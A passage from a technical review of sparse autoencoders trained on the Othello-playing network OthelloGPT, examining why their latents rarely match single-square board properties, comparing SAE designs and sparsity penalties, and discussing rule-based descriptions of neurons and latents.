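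If the best latent for each property fires only when that property holds, a coverage of 0.52 means that it fires in about 35% of the true cases, as if roughly three latents shared each property. A coverage of 0.78 means that it fires in about 64% of them. Many squares would then have one main latent for each colour, with other latents firing in the remaining cases.

A coverage of 0.78 is only modestly above the 0.67 that latents for "occupied" would get without distinguishing colour. A latent that never fires wrongly and catches 64% of cases has an AUROC of only 0.82, so it would fail Huben's test. An SAE could therefore have a coverage of 0.78 and a reconstruction score of 0.95 without a single latent that counts as a match by his standard. This makes the 9 of 180 and the 0.95 compatible, but the networks and SAEs also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different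 scoring methods.

### What a rebuilt board leaves open

Board reconstruction uses the true board to determine what each latent means, and researchers studying language models usually have no equivalent. This matters for Huben's worry about missed concepts, because a concept divided among dozens of latents may be almost as hard to find as one the SAE missed. The reconstruction score doesn't depend on the number of latents used to rebuild each square, so it can't distinguish an SAE that needs two latents per square from one that needs fifty.

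Using separate games for labelling and testing prevents an SAE from scoring high by memorizing whole positions. If an SAE had a latent for each position in the labelling games, every latent would have perfect precision on those games, but these latents would rarely fire on new games after the opening moves. To score 0.95 on the new games, the SAE must have latents for patterns that recur in positions outside the labelling games.

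Karvonen and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Bloom had asked about. Their measure, loss recovered, compares the network's prediction loss $H_*$ when the reconstruction replaces the activation with its normal loss $H_{\text{orig}}$ and its loss $H_0$ when the activation is set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

If the normal loss were 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction 2.1, and the loss with zeros 4.0, the SAE would have recovered 95% of the loss. Coverage and board reconstruction were highest among the SAEs that reconstructed activations well with relatively few active latents, so the SAEs that best matched the board also preserved what the network uses to predict moves.

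Loss recovered was similar for SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents, but coverage and board reconstruction were higher for the wider ones. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that their scores detect real improvements. That may be right, but a wider SAE also has more candidate latents for each property, which could raise coverage. Training SAEs of both widths on the random network would show how much of the improvement comes from having more candidates.

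The scores distinguish SAE designs less well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a design in which increasingly large, nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation alone. On the chess network, this design's coverage and reconstruction were about the same as those of four other designs when L0 was at most 150, and got somewhat worse above that. The designs may be equally good at representing a chessboard, or the scores may be too coarse to tell them apart. The choice of SAE can matter more in Othello, where board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight SAEs that Cao and colleagues compared at similar L0.

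Good reconstruction of the activations is a poor substitute for any of these scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Similarly, Huben's first SAE explained 83% of the variance but matched 5% of the properties. In both settings, the share recovered depends on how closely a latent must resemble a feature or property to count as a match. But the researchers built the features into the synthetic data, so a low match rate there is much stronger evidence against the SAE than it would be on OthelloGPT, where the network might represent combinations of squares instead of individual ones.

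## Why a sparse autoencoder may encode the board in other units

The argument for blaming the SAE also assumes that a sound SAE gives each variable its own latent. The training loss doesn't require this. It penalizes reconstruction error and the sum of activation values, and an SAE can often reduce that sum by representing groups of squares instead of single squares. This follows from simple arithmetic, but it is less clear whether it explains what SAEs trained on OthelloGPT actually do.

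### Sixty-four facts at every move

SAEs suit data in which most concepts are absent most of the time. For example, a latent for Arabic script can stay off while a language model processes an English recipe. But an Othello square always has a state, so an SAE with one latent for each of the 192 board properties would have 64 of them, or a third, active at every move.

An SAE can encode the board with fewer latents because its decoder adds the same constant vector $b_d$ to every reconstruction. If that vector contains the pattern for an empty board, the latents only have to record the discs. Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 positions from moves 10 to 34, in which an average of 27 squares held discs and 37 were empty. Over a whole game, the average is about 34 discs.

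Suppose that each state of each square adds its own unit vector to the activation, at right angles to all the others. Three different codes then reconstruct the board equally well:

| What the constant vector contains | Active latents | Sum of activation values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 64 |
| The average of the three states of each square | 64 | 52.3 |
| The "empty" vector of each square | 34 on average | 48.1 on average |

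If the constant vector holds the averages, a latent writes only the difference between one state and the average, which has a length of $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. If "empty" is the default, a latent writes the difference between "mine" and "empty", or between "theirs" and "empty", which has a length of $\sqrt{2}$. This last code has the smallest sparsity penalty and no latents for empty squares. Scoring it against all 192 properties would show a third of them missing, although the SAE had lost no information.

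Huben's first SAE couldn't use this shortcut because its decoder had no constant vector. That may partly explain why the first nine latents he matched were all for empty squares, although emptiness is also the easiest property to compute.

Even the sparsest of these codes needs latents that fire often, since a typical disc property is true in about 27% of positions. The average latent in Huben's SAE fired on 12% of positions. In an SAE with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 219, the average is 2.7%, so at most a tenth of the latents can fire on 27% of positions or more. Bloom had predicted that Huben's latents would fire too rarely to match the probe directions one to one. These averages don't confirm his prediction, because 128 disc latents would account for only 34 of the 219 active latents, but they do mean that most latents in a wide SAE must represent something rarer than a disc on a square.

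### The cost of keeping squares separate

Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors at right angles, where the network adds $u$ when C4 is mine and $v$ when D4 is mine. If both are true, the activation contains $u+v$. An SAE with a latent for each square gives both an activation value of 1, so the sum is 2. An SAE with one latent for the pair needs the decoder direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, because decoder directions have length 1, and an activation value of $\sqrt{2}$:

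$$1 + 1 = 2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \lVert u + v \rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 .$$

For two squares, a joint latent gives the same reconstruction as separate latents with a 29% smaller penalty. For $k$ squares, the penalty is $k$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with a joint latent. If we count active latents instead of adding up their values, the penalty falls further, from $k$ to 1. This is the basis for Bloom's prediction that an SAE might learn "A and B" and "A and not B" even if the network represents A.

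An SAE's encoder can compute these conjunctions in one step by adding $k$ readings, each 1 if its property holds and 0 if not, subtracting $k-1$, and applying the ReLU. The result is 1 if every property holds and 0 otherwise. The latents for single squares must then stay off when the joint latent fires, or the code is no sparser. A latent for "C4 is mine but D4 isn't" can do this by reading along $u - v$ and writing along $u$. Huben's first SAE used the same vector for reading and writing, which rules this out. When he used separate vectors, his count of single-square matches nevertheless rose slightly.

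Joint codes need more latents. If we divide the board into groups of $k$ squares and give every possible state of each group its own latent, we need $(64/k) \times 3^k$ latents. Of these, $64/k$ are active at a time, and their activations sum to $64/\sqrt{k}$.

| Squares in a group | Latents needed | Active latents | Sum of activation values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
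| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 |
| 64 | $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ | 1 | 8 |

Representing squares in pairs takes only 50% more latents than representing them singly. Huben's SAE, with 1,024 latents, had room for pairs. An SAE with 8,192 has room for groups of four but not groups of eight. If an SAE had to reconstruct only the board, and every square mattered equally, there would be little reason to expect one of the usual size to represent single squares.

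Othello is an extreme case because every square has a state at every move, so representing two squares with joint latents always cuts their combined sparsity penalty by 29%. In ordinary text, two independent concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs would occur together in one input out of 10,000, and a joint latent would cut their combined penalty by only about 0.3%. Huben was worried about what SAEs might miss in language models, and this difference makes his result a weaker guide to them, at least for concepts that rarely occur together.

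### When single concepts win

If latents are scarce, an SAE may have to leave out a concept to make this saving. Demian Till gives a small example in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, with three concepts and an SAE that has three latents. Two of the concepts, A and B, are common and often occur together, while C is rare. The SAE could learn one latent for each concept, or it could learn latents for A alone, B alone, and A with B, and leave C out.

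We can put numbers on this with the loss that Karvonen and colleagues use. Let A and B occur together, without C, in a share $p$ of inputs, and let C occur only by itself, in a share $q$. All three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The joint latent saves $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$ whenever A and B occur together. Leaving out C adds a reconstruction error of 1 whenever C occurs, but also saves the penalty $\lambda$ on its latent. For small enough $\lambda$ (below about 0.7), the code with the joint latent therefore has the lower loss if

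$$0.59\,\lambda\,p > (1-\lambda)\,q .$$

For the autoencoder to encode combinations rather than single concepts, A and B must occur together about 15 times as often as C occurs when $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 1.7 times as often when $\lambda = 0.5$. A stronger penalty therefore makes the autoencoder more likely to encode combinations.

In the second code, no latent represents C, either alone or as part of a combination. This is closer to Huben's worry than the case where several latents share a property, because no rule for combining latents could recover C. Till expects that a wider SAE might not help much, since it could use the extra latents for more combinations of common concepts before representing rare ones.

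Till's example also assumes that A and B always appear in roughly the same proportions. If A is sometimes strong when B is weak and sometimes the reverse, a joint latent with a fixed direction reconstructs both cases badly, so the SAE needs several joint latents or two separate ones. Fixed proportions are probably more realistic in Othello than in language because board properties are either true or false, but the network may not write each square with the same strength throughout the game.

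Something similar happens when one property implies another. For example, C4 can be a legal move only if it is empty. Suppose the network has a direction for each of these facts. With a separate latent for each direction, both latents would be active whenever C4 is a legal move, and the sparsity penalty would be 2. The penalty would fall by 0.59 if the legal-move latent wrote both directions and the "empty" latent stayed off. Researchers call this feature absorption because the narrower latent absorbs the broader one's direction.

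The latent for "empty" then misses positions where the square is playable. If C4 is playable in 30% of the positions where it is empty, the latent fires in only the other 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 and its AUROC is 0.85, below the 0.9 that Huben required. Judged by its score alone, the latent is a mediocre detector of empty squares, but it detects "C4 is empty and not playable" perfectly.

### Runs of discs

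Joint latents are most useful when the same combinations recur, and the rules of Othello produce some combinations often. Every legal move leaves at least three discs of the mover's colour in an unbroken line: the new disc, one or more flipped discs and the disc at the far end. To the next player, these are all "theirs". A commenter on Huben's report suggested that SAEs might represent these lines directly if that lowered the loss. He added that changing the training method might not help much in that case, but changing the data could.

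Covering runs also takes far fewer latents than covering arbitrary groups of squares. The board contains 518 straight segments of three or more squares, so 1,036 latents would be enough for every run of "mine" and every run of "theirs". But runs cross. If a disc belongs to both a row and a diagonal and a latent fires for each, the decoder adds that disc's contribution twice. An SAE would need further latents, or weaker activation values, to correct the excess.

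Huben's latent for five white discs from F2 to F6 looks like a run of this sort. Five separate latents would add 5 to the sparsity penalty and a joint one 2.24, so the joint latent lowers the penalty by 2.76 whenever the whole run is present, compared with 0.59 for a pair. A run of five therefore reduces the average penalty as much as a pair does if it occurs about a fifth as often. If squares were independent and each was white 27% of the time, a given pair would be white in 7.3% of positions and a given run of five in only 0.14%, which is about a tenth of the frequency needed to match the pair. Either runs like F2 to F6 are much more common than independence would make them, which is plausible given how discs flip, or something other than the sparsity penalty produced the latent. Counting runs in random games, which requires no neural network, would help decide between these explanations.

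The latent isn't a clean conjunction, though, because it also responded weakly to the same run on the E file.

In *Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT* (2024), Andrew Quaisley makes the related prediction that SAEs will find fewer latents for single squares in Othello than in a game such as chess, because the rules restrict which Othello boards are likely. Results from Karvonen and colleagues provide a rough test, which doesn't clearly support the prediction. Their best coverage is 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, which seems to go against it. The scores on networks with random weights are 0.11 and 0.27, so training adds 0.37 in chess and only 0.25 in Othello, which fits the prediction better. But if the published Othello scores are two-thirds of the correct values, as the evaluation code suggests they may be, training adds about 0.37 in Othello too.

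### Conjunctions that the network computes

Some conjunctions may come from OthelloGPT itself. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits a decision tree to every MLP neuron in the network. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from up to four successive yes-or-no tests on the board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explain more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that the trees explain this well are most common in layers 5 and 6, while layers 0 to 4 appear to build the representation of the board.

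A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next square on a diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine. These conditions make the empty square a legal move. When the neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the whole conjunction has its own direction. An SAE with a latent along that direction would describe the network correctly, and splitting the latent into three, one for each square, would make the description worse.

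In the same paper, decision trees that split on readings along probe directions did about as well as trees that split on the true board. This is consistent with a network that first represents single squares and then computes conjunctions from them. Since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, activations after layer 5 could contain both. A complete SAE would then need latents for both, and one that found the conjunctions but missed the squares would be incomplete.

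The depth at which researchers find single-square latents is consistent with this picture. A commenter who trained SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents on Li and colleagues' original network rarely found latents for single squares in late layers, where he mostly found combinations of a few neighbouring squares. He found more single-square latents in the middle layers, including some outside the ring around the centre. He suggested that by the late layers only the legality of moves matters, so the network's signals for single squares have probably become weaker. That would affect an SAE more than a probe, because an SAE gains little from reconstructing a weak signal, while a probe can amplify it. Brodjian and colleagues' edits also suggest that these signals weaken, since single edits to the board stopped working in the later layers even though probes still read the board accurately.

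Layer depth can't be the whole explanation, because Huben's count rose only to 33 of 180 even after he tried earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights.

A 2023 student project, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, measured SAE reconstruction error at different layers. For SAEs with 8,192 latents, the mean squared error rose from 0.370 at layer 0 to 0.833 at layer 3, then fell to 0.744 at layer 4. The project interprets the overall rise as a sign that more abstract features are harder for an SAE to reconstruct. But the error isn't divided by the variance of the activations, so it could rise because activations are larger in later layers, even if the SAEs captured the same share of the information. The same problem affects the project's comparison with Pythia-70m, a small language model, where the errors were between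 0.056 and 0.148.

The project also found latents at layer 4 that seemed to track the region of the next move. In 90% of the positions where one of them was active, the next move fell in a cluster of squares at the bottom of the board. The project suggests that good strategy makes some moves predictable. In random games, which have no strategy, a latent could reach 90% only if nearly all the legal moves lay in the same region, as sometimes happens late in a game. Either way, the latent is about possible moves rather than the owner of any one square.

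### Changing the pressure towards sparsity

If the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs away from single squares, changing it should change how many single squares they find. Quaisley tried this using Huben's retrained network and code. He trained SAEs on activations after layer 3 with seven methods of encouraging sparsity, and one SAE with none. He then counted the properties for which at least one latent had an AUROC above 0.9. The table gives his best result for each method.

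| How the SAE keeps latents off | Properties matched, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No pressure towards sparsity | 1 |
| Penalty on the sum of activation values (the usual L1) | 29 |
| Penalty on a smoothed count of active latents | 38 |
| Penalty on the squared sum divided by the sum of squares | 21 |
| Penalty on everything except the $k$ largest values | 28 |
| Keep only the $k$ largest values | 34 |
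| Keep the $k$ largest values and shrink the rest almost to zero | 45 |
| Keep a number of values that depends on the input | 43 |

In the first two rows, the SAE trained without a sparsity penalty matched only one property, while the one trained with the usual penalty matched 29. Without the penalty, training does not favor one set of directions over another that reconstructs the activations equally well. So the penalty seems to bring latents close to single squares, even if it also rewards combinations.

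Keeping only the $k$ largest values removes the penalty on their size, so the saving from 2 to 1.41 no longer applies. But a joint latent still takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two, which is a stronger reason to merge squares than the saving was. This method matched 34 properties, slightly more than the usual penalty did. The version that shrinks the remaining values did best with $k = 70$, close to the 64 a square-by-square code would need. That may be a coincidence, since Quaisley tried only a limited number of settings.

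Quaisley doesn't regard the results as strong evidence for replacing the usual penalty. He chose settings partly by guesswork, trained the SAEs in small batches and counted matches only for those that looked promising. Differences between 29 and 34 matches could easily come from this search, but the difference between 1 and 29 is much harder to explain that way.

Results from p-annealing on Li and colleagues' original network raise the same doubt. Karvonen and colleagues introduced this method, which penalises $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ instead of $\sum_i f_i$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. At $p = 0.2$, two separate latents, each with a value of 1, still add 2 to the penalty, while a joint latent adds $(\sqrt{2})^{0.2}$, or 1.07. Merging them therefore reduces the penalty by 46%, compared with 29% at $p = 1$. If this reduction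 controlled which units SAEs learned, p-annealing should have made single-square latents rarer, but it raised coverage compared with the usual penalty.

The effect may depend more on how many latents are active (L0) than on the form of the penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that L0 has a correct value for a given SAE and dataset, and is not just a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features because this improves reconstruction with few latents. If L0 is too high, training finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. The paper proposes a method for estimating the correct L0. The method works in toy models, and in SAEs on language models its estimate matches the L0 at which small sets of latents classify text best.

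Neighbouring Othello squares are strongly correlated, so an SAE with too low an L0 should mix them. To represent each square separately, an SAE on OthelloGPT needs an L0 of 34 or 64, plus more for the latest move, the discs that have just flipped and the legal moves. Cao and colleagues chose the best setting for each of eight SAE designs by an average of four scores, and the chosen SAEs had a mean L0 of 219. This suggests that these SAEs used several latents per square or represented a good deal besides the board, but the mean doesn't show which. Two of the four scores measure reconstruction, which usually improves as more latents become active, so the selection may have favoured a high L0.

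### Wider SAEs and smaller pieces

With enough latents, the loss in the table of groups keeps falling as the groups get larger, until each position has its own latent. A commenter on Till's post points out more generally that an SAE with unlimited width and data could achieve perfect reconstruction and sparsity by splitting every concept as far as possible. That would take exponentially many latents and discard all the structure in the data. People must therefore want more from an SAE than reconstruction and sparsity.

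Nothing in the loss makes an SAE stop splitting at single squares, or at any other unit. The units it finds depend partly on its width. Till describes this in SAEs that Anthropic trained on a small language model. An SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to the word "the" in mathematical prose. An SAE with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in texts about complex analysis and in texts about topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that the finer latents might be closer to the model's true features. Till thinks it more likely that the model has separate features for "the" and for each topic, and that the wider SAE has room for more of their combinations.

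If Othello worked the same way, a wider SAE should split "C4 is mine" into more pieces, and the best single latent should do worse. But the wider SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained had higher coverage. This doesn't rule out splitting, since a wider SAE can contain both single-square latents and combinations, but at 8,192 latents splitting hasn't yet reduced the match with single squares.

As a remedy, Till proposes an extra penalty on pairs of similar decoder directions. In the earlier example, latents for "C4 and D4 are both mine" and "C4 is mine and D4 is theirs" would have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain the direction for C4. Latents for single squares wouldn't overlap if the network's directions for different squares were at right angles. A commenter tried the penalty on a one-layer model with an 8,192-latent SAE, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828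 at almost the same L0. The penalty therefore needn't damage reconstruction much, but the test didn't show that the latents became simpler. The penalty could also do harm in Othello, where the network's own directions for neighbouring squares seem to be related.

### Eight autoencoders and one set of labels

These arguments explain why a good SAE might not match the board properties, but they don't explain why SAEs trained on the same network differ so much from each other. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 latents, using the same labels and activations after the same layer. Board reconstruction, which uses all the latents together, ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

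The designs differ in how they select active latents. The standard SAE penalises the sum of activation values, and p-annealing changes that penalty during training. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from its strength, and one of the eight designs combines gating with p-annealing. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per activation across a batch. In SpaDE, from earlier work by Hindupur and others, latents compete according to how close the activation is to each latent's prototype vector. Cao and colleagues added a version that uses angles instead of distances.

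Each SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and Othello can violate that assumption. For example, TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation. This would suit a code with 64 active latents at every move much better than one that records only discs, because the number of discs grows from 5 after the first move to 63 after the 59th. For a disc-only code, a TopK SAE with $k = 34$ would have far too many active latents early in the game and too few late in it. BatchTopK and the standard SAE can use more latents for fuller boards.

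To make the comparison fairer, Cao and colleagues averaged the L0 values of the designs' best-scoring settings to get the target of 219, then chose the SAE of each design with the L0 nearest to it. These SAEs had L0 values between 184 and 260. These differences in sparsity seem too small to explain why one score is twice another, though the effect of L0 could vary between designs.

The labels can't account for the spread either. If they described the board in the wrong variables, they would do so for all eight SAEs, yet one reached 0.938. The activations evidently contain the board in a form that an SAE can preserve and a simple rule can recover. A score of 0.464 on the same activations must therefore come from the SAE or from how its latents interact with the metric.

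Cao and colleagues point out that the eight SAEs differ in more than design. Five came from Karvonen and colleagues and were trained on raw activations. Cao and colleagues trained the other three (BatchTopK and the two versions of SpaDE) on activations they had first centred and rescaled. They scored each SAE on the kind of input it was trained on, but if the three new SAEs sit at one end of the range, the data preparation or the training could still explain part of the gap. They also note that matching L0 may keep a design from its own best setting. The angle-based version of SpaDE had the lowest L0 of the eight, although it was at the upper limit of what it could reach.

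The score could exaggerate the differences between SAEs, because an SAE with many latents just below the precision threshold of 0.95 would score badly even if it had lost little information. Lowering the threshold for all eight SAEs, or training a small classifier on their latents, would show how much board information the lowest-scoring SAE had lost.

Even with these confounds, the spread across SAEs limits how well Bloom's objection can defend any one of them. If eight SAEs divide the same activations in different ways, they can't all reveal the units that OthelloGPT uses. A researcher would at least want to see the same gap in SAEs of several designs before concluding from a missing C4 latent that the network doesn't represent single squares.

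## Judging latents by rules, move legality and other descriptions

A researcher searching for a C4 latent starts with a label and looks for a latent that matches it. One can also start with a latent, or with one of the network's own neurons, and look for the description that best predicts when it is active. If the candidate descriptions can express "C4 is empty and not playable", a latent for it would then count as a success rather than as a mediocre detector of empty squares.

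He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention and MLP layer in a six-layer Othello network with a width of 128. The SAEs therefore show what each layer adds to the residual stream. Many first-layer latents responded to a move on a particular square, sometimes together with its effect, such as flipping the disc to its right. Latents in the middle layers described the current board. The researchers concluded that SAEs find "*all* types of features discovered by probing".

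This is consistent with Huben's 9 of 180, because a type is not the same as a property. Huben's nine latents for empty squares would be enough to count the type "empty" as found. The latents for moves and their flips are more relevant here, because none of the 192 board properties describes them.

### Neurons that follow rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends a 2024 project that traced what single neurons do. One neuron in the second layer fires when B4 and C4 are occupied and the opponent has just played A4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This update is reasonable because a move on A4 may well have flipped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. It can be wrong if the move flipped discs along a different line, but later layers usually correct the error.

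The best guess from the 2024 project was that OthelloGPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. The A4 rule, for example, doesn't apply to other parts of the board. The project's results couldn't rule out that the network also has a more compact method.

It is hard to say what a compact method would look like in this network. The early layers at move 20 can't use the finished board from move 19, because the network only completes that board in later layers. The network also has too few layers to replay the whole game, so it has to work on all the squares in parallel, and almost any program that does this will look like a long list of local checks. A short procedure could still generate the whole list, so a "bag of heuristics" may also be an "algorithm".

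If the account is right, the A4 neuron could justify an SAE latent that detects every single square poorly, as the legal-move neurons described earlier could, because it adds one vector that changes three squares at once. Rules like this are most likely to be good units in early layers, before the network has summed and corrected its estimates.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search for such rules with the decision trees described earlier, which explain nearly half the neurons in layer 5 well. Each tree can test any of 320 statements about the board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. Lasso regression, which predicts the activation from a weighted sum of the same statements, did worse, even though it can use all 320 and a tree with four levels uses at most 15 tests. The neurons therefore seem to respond to combinations of facts and not just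 to their sum.

To check that the rules describe something the network uses, the paper replaced well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average values made accuracy drop sharply.

In a second, more specific test, the paper chose two patterns for each playable square that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, at equal distances from the centre. It switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4.

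| Effect of switching off the neurons | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% |

The abstract describes the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching pattern, but measured by the average drop in probability, it is only twice as strong. In about two thirds of positions with the matching pattern, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal, as the paper also concludes.

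A rule for when a neuron fires doesn't show what the neuron does. In the paper, two of the four neurons that best matched the description "G2 has just flipped" write "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as expected, but the other two do something else. Descriptions of SAE latents could have the same problem, because they are usually based only on activation values.

This approach also depends partly on probes. One of the paper's scores checks whether a tree uses the same board facts as those identified from the neuron's input weights along probe directions, which the paper treats as "a reference ground truth". If the probe directions were wrong, a correct tree could score badly.

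### Rules for latents

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at UCLA, Zhang (2026) applied decision trees to latents. The network has six layers and a width of 128, and plays on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream after each layer and a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its latents describe a computation instead of an activation.

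The training also differs from that of the SAEs discussed so far. Zhang put each SAE's output back into the frozen network and trained the SAE to predict the next move with few active latents. The loss doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the original activation, so the SAE can drop information that doesn't affect the network's moves. This is useful for finding what the network needs for its moves, but the SAE can also replace the activation with a different vector that happens to lead to the same moves.

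With an SAE or transcoder in place, between 99.3% and 99.6% of the network's top predictions were legal, compared with 99.62% without one. Zhang argues that latents the trees can't explain must therefore reflect the network's representations rather than poor training. That doesn't follow, because many different sets of latents could preserve the same predictions.

The trees could include tests of about 700 yes-or-no statements, covering both sets of colour labels, flips, recent moves, the stage of the game, corners and edges, and the number of legal moves. Each tree could make up to ten tests in a row. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached it. The table shows the percentage of latents that the trees predicted with an F1 above 0.99, which is Zhang's main measure, and above 0.90.

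| Layer | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 84.9 |
| 1 | 28.2 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 63.8 | 10.4 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 4.9 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 4.1 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 43.3 | 1.8 | 70.8 |

Zhang's conclusion that latents become harder to interpret with depth holds for near-perfect descriptions, but the trend largely disappears at the lower threshold. At that threshold, the share of SAE latents that pass rises until layer 2 and falls clearly only in the last layer, while the share of transcoder latents that pass is higher in layer 5 than in layers 2 to 4. Zhang cautions that most of the fits in layer 5 come from deep trees that people can't really understand. The layer 5 SAE has more latents with an F1 above 0.99 than the layer 0 SAE (280 against 221), but it has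 nearly seven times as many latents altogether.

Near-perfect rules are also rare among the latents that matter most for predictions. Zhang removed the least active transcoder latents in each layer until accuracy was about to fall. Of the 800 latents that remained in layer 5, 494 had an F1 above 0.90, but only two were above 0.99.

Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees, to find out why some latents are hard to describe. Forests rarely did much better. For 20% of SAE latents and 13% of transcoder latents, neither method reached 0.9, and Zhang infers that the list of statements lacks the right concepts. The exact shares are uncertain. In this comparison, both methods score above 0.9 for 70.3% of SAE latents, but according to the counts behind the table, a single tree does so for only 49.8% of all SAE latents. The two analyses must have scored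 the trees differently.

Zhang also edited latents in six experiments, all on the same 32-move game. In the first, he swapped the values of two transcoder latents so that the network would act as if a different square had just been played. The network's probability for a move that would be legal only after that other move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, he set to zero an SAE latent that was active until someone played a certain square. This cut the probability of playing there by more than 90%.

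Editing the board took more latents. Zhang zeroed ten in the layer 4 SAE to make the network act as if the opponent had no disc on one square. The probability of moves that would be legal only after this change rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, while zeroing an unrelated latent left it at 20.4%. The starting value is strange, because these moves were illegal on the real board and should have had almost no probability. A repeat on another square is more convincing, as the probability rose from 1.1% to 21.8%.

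In a similar experiment on a transcoder, Zhang zeroed nine latents but used only one unrelated latent as a control. Zeroing nine unrelated latents of similar strength would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the number of latents fits the earlier evidence that several latents often share one board property.

### Legal moves

Bloom had doubts about which latents an SAE should find, but he made one exception, with good reason, for "this square is a legal move". In its last step, the network rescales the final activation and scores each move by taking the dot product with a fixed vector for that move. Its predictions are almost always legal, so these scores must separate legal moves from illegal ones. For the final activation, we can therefore find the directions for legality in the network's weights, without training a probe.

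Earlier layers are more complicated, because a move can flank discs along many lines. Counting each line as a pattern, an 8 × 8 board has 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square. The 2024 project found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered about three quarters of the patterns. The network seems to compute legality in pieces, so a good SAE might have latents for single patterns in one layer and for whole legal moves in another.

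The project also found neurons in the last layer that detect when a move is legal but lower its probability. Switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons may help even out the probabilities, since training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same chance. If a latent did the same, the description "this move is legal" would be accurate about when it activates but would wrongly suggest that it makes the move more likely.

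Huben often found latents that seemed to classify legal moves, but several turned out to detect empty squares. Such latents score well because a legal move always lands on an empty square. Suppose C4 is empty in 47% of positions, and a move there is legal in 30% of those. A latent that fires whenever C4 is empty fires in every position where the move is legal, and in 38% of the positions where it isn't. Its AUROC for "C4 is legal" is therefore 0.81, although it doesn't track the lines of discs around C4. If the move were legal in more than about 72% of the positions where C4 is empty, the latent would pass Huben's threshold of 0.9.

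Huben spotted the problem by plotting the latents' activation values. Comparing only positions where C4 is empty would also reveal it, just as comparing only occupied squares does for colour.

Move legality may also explain part of the decline Zhang reports for deeper layers. Zhang thinks that layers 3 to 5 compute which moves are legal, but his statements include only the number and spread of legal moves, and apparently not whether a given square is playable. A tree would have to derive a square's legality from the discs around it, and with at most ten tests per position, it would often run out before checking every direction. Adding a statement for whether each square is playable would show how many of the unexplained latents represent legal moves.

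### Stable discs

A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* looked for SAE latents that track stable discs, using 104,000 positions. For each latent and square, it calculated how well the latent's firing predicted that the square held a stable disc. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4.

The paper counts a disc as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior with eight stable neighbours. The rule for edges is wrong as stated because it ignores colour. If A1 is black, B1 is white and C1 is empty, Black can play C1 and flip B1, but the paper's rule would label B1 stable.

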